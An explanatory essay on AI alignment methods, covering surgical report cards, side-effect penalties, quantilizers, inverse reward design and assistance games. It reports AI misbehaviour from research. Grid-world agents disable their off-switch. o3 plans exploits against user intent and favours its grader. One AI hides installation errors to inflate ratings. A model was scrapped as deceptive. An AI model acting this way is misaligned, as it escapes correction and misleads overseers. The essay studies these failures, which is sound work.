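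Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Their average illness, measured by their hospital stays and costs in the year before treatment, fell by 3.7% to 5.3%. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall, which suggests surgeons were selecting healthier people. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

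The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Among sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if the New York reports are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but did not change significantly if the assumed date is 1991.

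A published death rate can fall while more people die. Suppose 500 healthier patients and 500 sicker ones need a bypass. The operation carries a 1% risk of death for the healthier group and a 6% risk for the sicker group, who would face a 10% risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 35 patients die and the published rate is 3.5%. If they refuse the sicker group, the published rate falls to 1%, but 55 patients die.

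The adjustment for illness didn't remove this incentive. The state's formula might include whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, which the surgeon can see. A surgeon might also refuse a risky patient because a few unlucky deaths could ruin the surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average.

The reports did some good, since more of the sicker heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers treat as a sign of better care. But the researchers conclude that the reports did more harm than good in the short run. Improvements in surgery that took longer might not show up by 1994, and the comparison assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trends as the rest of the country.

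The hospital's backers could avoid this particular mistake by counting deaths among everyone doctors refer for surgery, including those the hospital turns away. They would then have to follow patients the hospital never treated.

### Terms that nobody writes down

Employers leave much of what they want out of contracts and usually get most of it anyway. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. People can't foresee every event, and listing the ones they can takes time. They may also leave out terms that a court couldn't check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so developers should expect gaps even when they do their work well.

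A robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A worker paid per box will walk around the vase, though her contract, like the robot's reward, doesn't cover vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. She can work them out because she knows how other people would judge her.

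Developers can't fill the gap by telling the robot to disturb as little as possible. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that an AI will need a way to consult a community's norms and institutions as new situations arise. They offer this as a research agenda and don't say how to build such a system.

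They also suggest broadening the objective. When an employer can't specify everything that matters in a job, one solution in economics is to sell the business to the worker, who then bears the consequences of every decision. For an AI that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent might be a reward that also depends on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. The hospital could similarly add complaints and staff resignations to its death rate. This would probably have caught the tying of patients' wrists, because the nurses objected. It would do less for harms that nobody notices. (A method called inverse reward design treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete description.)

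### Penalising side effects

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage without teaching the AI any norms. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for side effects from the AI's reward. If the penalty is the right size, an AI crossing a room will walk around a vase, because a slightly shorter walk is worth less than the penalty for breaking the vase. An AI making an omelette will still break the eggs it needs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

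Their penalty measures how many possible situations the AI has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the AI can still reach state s and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has 100 possible states and the AI could reach 80 of them from the baseline. If it can reach only 40 of those after breaking the vase, the penalty is 0.4.

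The choice of baseline matters because using the starting state gives an AI a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an AI with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. In the hospital, such an AI might try to prevent every death, including those of patients who have refused treatment.

The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the AI had never acted. In another test, an AI with this baseline earned a reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it broke. The vase would have broken without the AI, so keeping it intact counted as a continuing side effect. A hospital AI with this flaw could save a patient, collect its reward on day 30, and let the patient die on day 31. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in their tests by comparing each action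 with doing nothing at that moment.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the AI's ability to pursue other goals. They call this attainable utility preservation. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the most reward the AI could expect to earn if it took the action and then pursued another goal, i. Suppose there are two other goals, on which the AI could score 10 and 6 after doing nothing. If pushing a crate into a corner changes these scores to 4 and 7, the total change is 7. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.29.

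Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They expected this because many goals depend on the same things. Someone who breaks a machine, for example, interferes with every goal that requires the machine. They tested the method in five small grid worlds:

| What the AI should avoid | Ordinary AI | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
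|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The tested version of relative reachability failed the vase test because it used the baseline in which the AI never acts. It failed the off-switch test because it penalises only losses. When an AI prevents its own shutdown, it keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains too, but a version of it that learned without a model of its surroundings still disabled the switch.

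These tests are old and very simple, and the AIs that passed all five had a perfect model of their world. Relative reachability in its exact form requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside such simple worlds. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the AI did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI isn't penalised for spilling it. Similarly, doing nothing during an operation might kill the patient, so lesser injuries could go unpenalised.

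Neither penalty distinguishes the changes people mind from those they welcome. Heavy sedation wears off, so the simplest form of relative reachability may not penalise it, while saving a life may be penalised because it changes a great deal. Raising λ doesn't help, because it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In the grid worlds, an AI with λ above 1 never reached its goal.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

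The Outcome Pump caused an explosion because its owner asked for as much distance as possible. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that firefighters get the mother 30 metres away and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the owner had asked only for at least 30 metres, a rescue would have been 100,000 times as likely as an explosion.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied a similar idea to AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the care plans that doctors would ordinarily write. As *when to use quantilization* explains, it ranks these plans by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Its expected cost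 then has a limit:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the AI picks from the best tenth of the doctors' plans, so it is at most ten times as likely as the doctors to choose any given plan. If one in a million of the doctors' plans is disastrous, the AI will choose a disastrous plan at most once in 100,000 times. An AI that maximised the objective would choose such a plan every time if it had the highest score. The limit applies to any kind of harm, including harms nobody has thought of, provided benefits don't count as negative harm.

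The method offers little protection against harms that are already common. If 5% of the doctors' plans use too much sedation and those plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose them half the time. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that people writing an objective may forget some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. This assumption might not hold at the hospital, since staff can stop noticing a bad habit.

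The limit also grows when the AI makes many choices. If it chooses separately for each of ten patients, a harmful pattern across all ten can become up to ten billion times as likely as before. The hospital could avoid this by having the AI choose one plan for the whole year, but that would require a large supply of realistic year-long plans. Even then, the AI would rarely discover anything new. If a treatment appears in one in a billion of the doctors' plans, the AI would choose it at most once in 100 million times.

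### What language models already understand

These methods date from before AI could explain what people leave unsaid. Any leading chatbot can now explain why the owner of the Outcome Pump would object to an explosion. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this makes specifying human values much easier than Yudkowsky and others had expected. Developers can describe an outcome to a model such as GPT-4, get a judgement close to an ordinary person's, and use that judgement instead of writing down a whole morality themselves. Barnett did not claim that an AI that understands human values will act on them.

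In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay is about how much designers must get an AI to want. On this view, a model that can recite every objection to an explosion might still cause one, because it can know what people value without wanting the same things.

Some argue that training corrects beliefs more reliably than motives. An AI will make bad predictions if it misunderstands biology, but it may still predict well if it cares about the wrong things. Critics reply that developers decide what training rewards, so they can penalise a cruel answer just as they penalise a false one. They add that a model that has learned not to lie can later learn when a lie is justified. Their reply is good if bad motives produce bad answers during training, but weaker if an AI with other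 aims gives the right answers because it knows what its trainers want.

Developers also need to connect the language model's judgement to the AI that acts. If the hospital rewarded its planning AI whenever the language model approved a care plan, the planning AI could learn to exploit the language model's mistakes.

Recent evidence suggests that understanding a user's intention is not enough to make a model follow it. In METR's tests, o3 planned an exploit that it could recognise as going against the user's intention. In a study by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 kept or broke a promise depending largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

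Other results support Barnett. GPT-5 Thinking mostly agreed with the participants in OpenAI's survey about which responses were better. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers can get a model to respect unstated wishes in most ordinary tasks. If the model respects those wishes only because it expects a reward, it might stop once it is confident that nobody will check.

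The hospital can use a model's understanding without relying only on its motives. Before the planning AI's recommendations take effect, a separate language model could review them and flag any that the backers probably didn't want, such as tying patients' wrists or refusing the sickest people. Staff could then decide whether the warning was right. The model would be less helpful with the patient who refuses treatment on day 25, because the backers disagree about what should happen.

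## Learning the objective from people instead of stating it

The backers corrected the hospital's objective each time someone noticed a problem, such as tied wrists or heavy sedation. With value learning, they wouldn't have to write a complete objective, because the AI would infer what people want and revise its conclusions as it saw more evidence.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose a doctor will keep patients in hospital for two extra days to spare them an hour of severe pain, but not for three. If she is choosing well, she considers avoiding that hour worth between two and three extra days in hospital. Shi and Knox fit their weights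 by asking people to choose between trips, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the AI only observes what people do.

Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that gives every outcome the same score fits anything the doctor does, because it makes every choice equally good. Researchers therefore need an extra rule for picking one reward.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes other problems with having a robot watch a person and adopt the reward it infers. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she has no reason to show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

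An alternative to stating the objective, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward. The reward depends on a quantity, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities when the human acts. Because the robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, it has a reason to learn θ from the human, who also has a reason to teach it.

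In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She does best by giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. So an AI should not assume that people who are teaching it are acting on their immediate preferences.

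### Why uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept correction

An AI that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for a human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the plan is.

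Suppose the hospital's AI is considering moving a patient's operation to an earlier date. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because she wants to see her daughter first. The patient knows which value is correct.

| What the AI does | Expected value to the patient |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
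| Proposes the plan and waits | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the patient stops the plan only if it is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains by waiting whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

People make mistakes, though. If the patient chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one-third. If the AI becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the AI should wait only if the patient chooses wrongly less than about 2% of the time.

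Sometimes an AI is right not to defer. For example, the researchers say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But as an AI becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to the patient, even if its confidence is misplaced. The hospital would therefore need other safeguards, such as preventing the AI from starting an operation without a surgeon's approval.

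### Treating a stated objective as evidence

The hospital could learn from people and still use its stated objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward she intends. She wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence only about those situations.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so her reward favours short routes and discourages grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive into it.

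The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for features such as the number of grass squares crossed, and let w be a candidate for the weights she really wants. Let φ(w̃) be the average count of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The robot then calculates

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

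P(w) is the probability of the candidate before the robot sees Alice's reward. The product w·φ(w̃) is how good the behaviour Alice's reward produces would be if w were right, and β reflects how skilled Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it scores all behaviour highly.

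Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass, and she wrote the dirt reward. Candidate w₁ scores the dirt route at 2 and the grass route at 0, while w₂ does the reverse. With β = 1, if Alice wanted w₁, she would write the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. If she wanted w₂, the probability would be about 12%. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the robot now assigns w₁ a probability of about 88%.

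The robot has learned nothing about lava because no route in training crossed any. The lava count is zero, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and candidates that score each lava square at +5, 0 and −5 keep their original probabilities. Suppose these probabilities are equal and each dirt square scores −1. The robot can take a route of nine dirt squares, or a shortcut of three dirt squares and two lava squares.

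| Score per lava square | Shortcut | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 7 | −9 |
| 0 | −3 | −9 |
| −5 | −13 | −9 |
| **Average** | **−3** | **−9** |
| **Worst case** | **−13** | **−9** |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut across the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, which keeps it on the dirt.

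In their simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when Alice had not built a lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the program sometimes classified lava as the target. For the robots that used inverse reward design, the inference was harder because Alice's reward now depended on the program's labels and was no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

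The method also prevented a simple kind of gaming. The readings from two sensors always matched in training, but on the test map some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a square that registered as the target on both.

In the hospital example, the equivalent of lava is any kind of care that was rare when the backers wrote their objective. They had ordinary wards in mind, where staff seldom sedated every confused patient. "Fewer deaths within 30 days" is good evidence that they want better care of the usual kind, but hardly any evidence about whether they would accept mass sedation. An AI using inverse reward design could avoid mass sedation even if nobody had thought to forbid it. The backers would have to record which situations they had considered, because the calculation depends on those situations.

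This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar squares that contained gold, because the table would look the same. A hospital's AI might similarly reject a new treatment that could save many lives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask designers about such cases.

A cautious AI also needs a standard of comparison, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features. The hospital could use ordinary care as its reference. But caution won't help if none of the candidate rewards is close to what people want.

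### What choices and ratings leave out

An AI that learns from people can observe their choices and ratings but not their values. Suppose a patient skips her exercises after surgery. She may prefer to rest and be choosing well, want to recover and be choosing badly, or have no preference and be following a habit. Each explanation combines an assumption about what she wants with one about how she chooses, and all three predict the same behaviour.

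Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if the AI can assume anything about how a person chooses. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as that the patient is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does, or that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

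Watching the patient for longer can't show whether skipping her exercises was a mistake, so the AI needs assumptions about what counts as one. People share many of these assumptions. If the patient later says she regrets skipping the exercises, her family will conclude that she chose badly. A language model has probably learned many of the same assumptions from human writing, so the problem may be less serious in practice than the theorem suggests. The hospital would still have to decide when its AI may treat a patient's choice as a mistake, because learning from patients would do little to protect them if the AI could dismiss any refusal of treatment as one.

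Behaviour can leave the reward uncertain even if people never make mistakes. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable given different kinds of data. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, waiting has a reward of 4, and a doctor always prefers the treatment. Her choice fits a reward of 10 for a cure and 0 for a failure, but it also fits the reverse, because the treatment's average reward is 5 either way.

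Then an improved treatment cures 90% of patients. It scores 9 under the sensible reward and 1 under the perverse one, so an AI that had learned the perverse reward would stop using the treatment just as it got better. This error is easy to spot, but a learned reward with thousands of variables could contain a subtler version of it.

Ratings can also mislead when raters see only part of what happened. Leon Lang and colleagues studied this problem in 2024, using examples such as an AI that installs software while a person reads the log. Suppose 20% of installations fail, and raters give 1 point to a log without errors and 0 to a log with errors. An AI that reports every error averages 0.8 points, while one that hides the error messages averages 1.0, even though just as many of its installations fail.

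Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an AI wastes effort proving that it did good work. This can happen if raters distrust short logs. The hospital faced a similar problem with its discharge file, and replacing the file with human reviewers would not solve it if they read only what the AI writes.

### An assistant that learns what to build

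In theory, an assistance game removes the incentive to fool raters, because the assistant's score depends on what the human really wants. But for years, researchers could solve only very small games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and allowed for humans who aren't fully rational.

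In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version of Minecraft in which an assistant that can't see the plan for a house helps a person build it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block they correctly place or remove and −1 for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong, so it learned that building loses points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan. The researchers trained it with a simulated human developed from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

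The simulated human needed 245 actions to build a house alone, 179 with AssistanceZero's help, and 241 with help from an assistant that had learned to imitate an expert helper. In a separate study, real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

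This is good evidence that an AI can learn a complicated goal while working with someone. But the training still relied on a checkable outcome. The simulator contained the finished house, so it could score every block exactly. Hospitals have no comparable plan that specifies good care. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model could judge whether a chatbot had completed a task, or that hidden tests could check an assistant's code. In both cases, the AI might learn to exploit flaws in the check.

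The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building.

Russell helped write many of these papers, from the one in 2000 to *AssistanceZero*. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that he gave an interview in autumn 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model because tests had shown it was deceptive. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he thinks nobody can build machines that know exactly what people want.

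Russell mainly criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a goal and the machine pursues it. This worked for a laboratory robot with commands such as "go to the lift", because people could foresee most of what it might do. He expects it to fail for powerful systems that act in the wider world. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to work alone, and he wants governments to certify models before release, as they certify airliners.

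His argument allows stated outcomes in narrow tasks with few possible side effects. It is also an argument against learned objectives if developers stop correcting them after training.

### What developers do now

The leading developers publish guidance for their models that consists mostly of values and rules of conduct. They also train skills such as mathematics and programming by rewarding checkable outcomes.

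Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways and relies mainly on Claude's judgement, but sets a few absolute limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should draw on conversations, memories and other context to understand those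 intentions and values. OpenAI is therefore asking its models to do a kind of value learning while they work.

The Spec also restricts what a model may do with its conclusions. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat this prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The restriction is a sensible response to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it lets the person decide what counts as a mistake. The AI could explain the consequences of refusing treatment to the patient on day 25, but it could not use its expectation that she would change her mind as grounds for overruling her refusal.

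The Spec also directly requires models to support correction and shutdown. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot accepts correction only while it is uncertain enough about what people want.

OpenAI does not want its models to independently pursue even its own broadest goal, benefiting humanity. *Our approach to the model spec*, which OpenAI wrote before the October changes, explains that models should instead follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would have to settle moral questions on everyone's behalf.

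Outcomes still matter in this guidance. Minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and the Spec tells models to control and report side effects. OpenAI now lets users override its rule on side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

Training may not produce the behavior a developer describes in a published document. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that the company is exploring new ways to teach them its values. Training on outcomes can also work against the behavior a developer wants. Rewarding a model for passing a test suite doesn't reward it for honesty, and o3 became more inclined to side with its grader during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have to check that the habits their models learn from outcomes don't undermine the conduct their documents describe.

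### How the approaches compare

| | Stated outcome | Learned objective | Written values and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | People can support it for different reasons, but may disagree about new cases | People can contribute without debating principles, but someone must combine conflicting evidence | People may endorse the same words and apply them differently |
| **Information needed** | A measure, reliable records and a formula | Many choices or corrections, and assumptions about people's mistakes | Clear guidance, and examples or judges for training |
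| **Ease of checking** | Easy if the records are complete | Hard, because nobody can observe preferences directly | Some rules are easy to check, but values such as care require judgement |
| **Failure under strong optimisation** | The AI sacrifices what the measure omits | The AI exploits errors in what it has learned | The AI finds loopholes or learns to appear compliant |

Value learning does not settle disagreements between people. If the doctor tells the AI to respect the refusal on day 25 and the charity tells it to continue treatment, the AI can learn that they disagree but not whose view should prevail. The basic assistance game avoids this problem because it has only one human. With three backers, someone would have to choose how to weight their preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A stated outcome at least gives the backers something definite to argue about before training starts.

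A stated outcome also needs less information and is easier to check. The hospital can compare a death count with a national register, but there is no similar record of what patients would have wanted. If the AI claims that a patient would have welcomed sedation, staff may have no independent way to verify this.

Learning the objective from people has an advantage in unfamiliar situations if the AI keeps asking questions and accepting corrections. It loses much of this advantage once developers stop updating the learned objective and optimise heavily for it. Marklund and colleagues argue that learned objectives can fail in the same way as written ones, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising too heavily for a learned reward made the results worse.

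The hospital could combine all three. It could state survival as an outcome, treat that statement as evidence about ordinary care, and have the AI ask staff before it recommends anything unusual. Written rules could require the AI to tell patients the truth and respect valid refusals. These safeguards could still all miss the same problem. If nurses have become used to heavy sedation, the death count won't reveal a problem, the nurses won't correct the AI, and the plan may not seem unusual enough for the AI to ask about it. The hospital would also need to ask former patients what the sedation was like.
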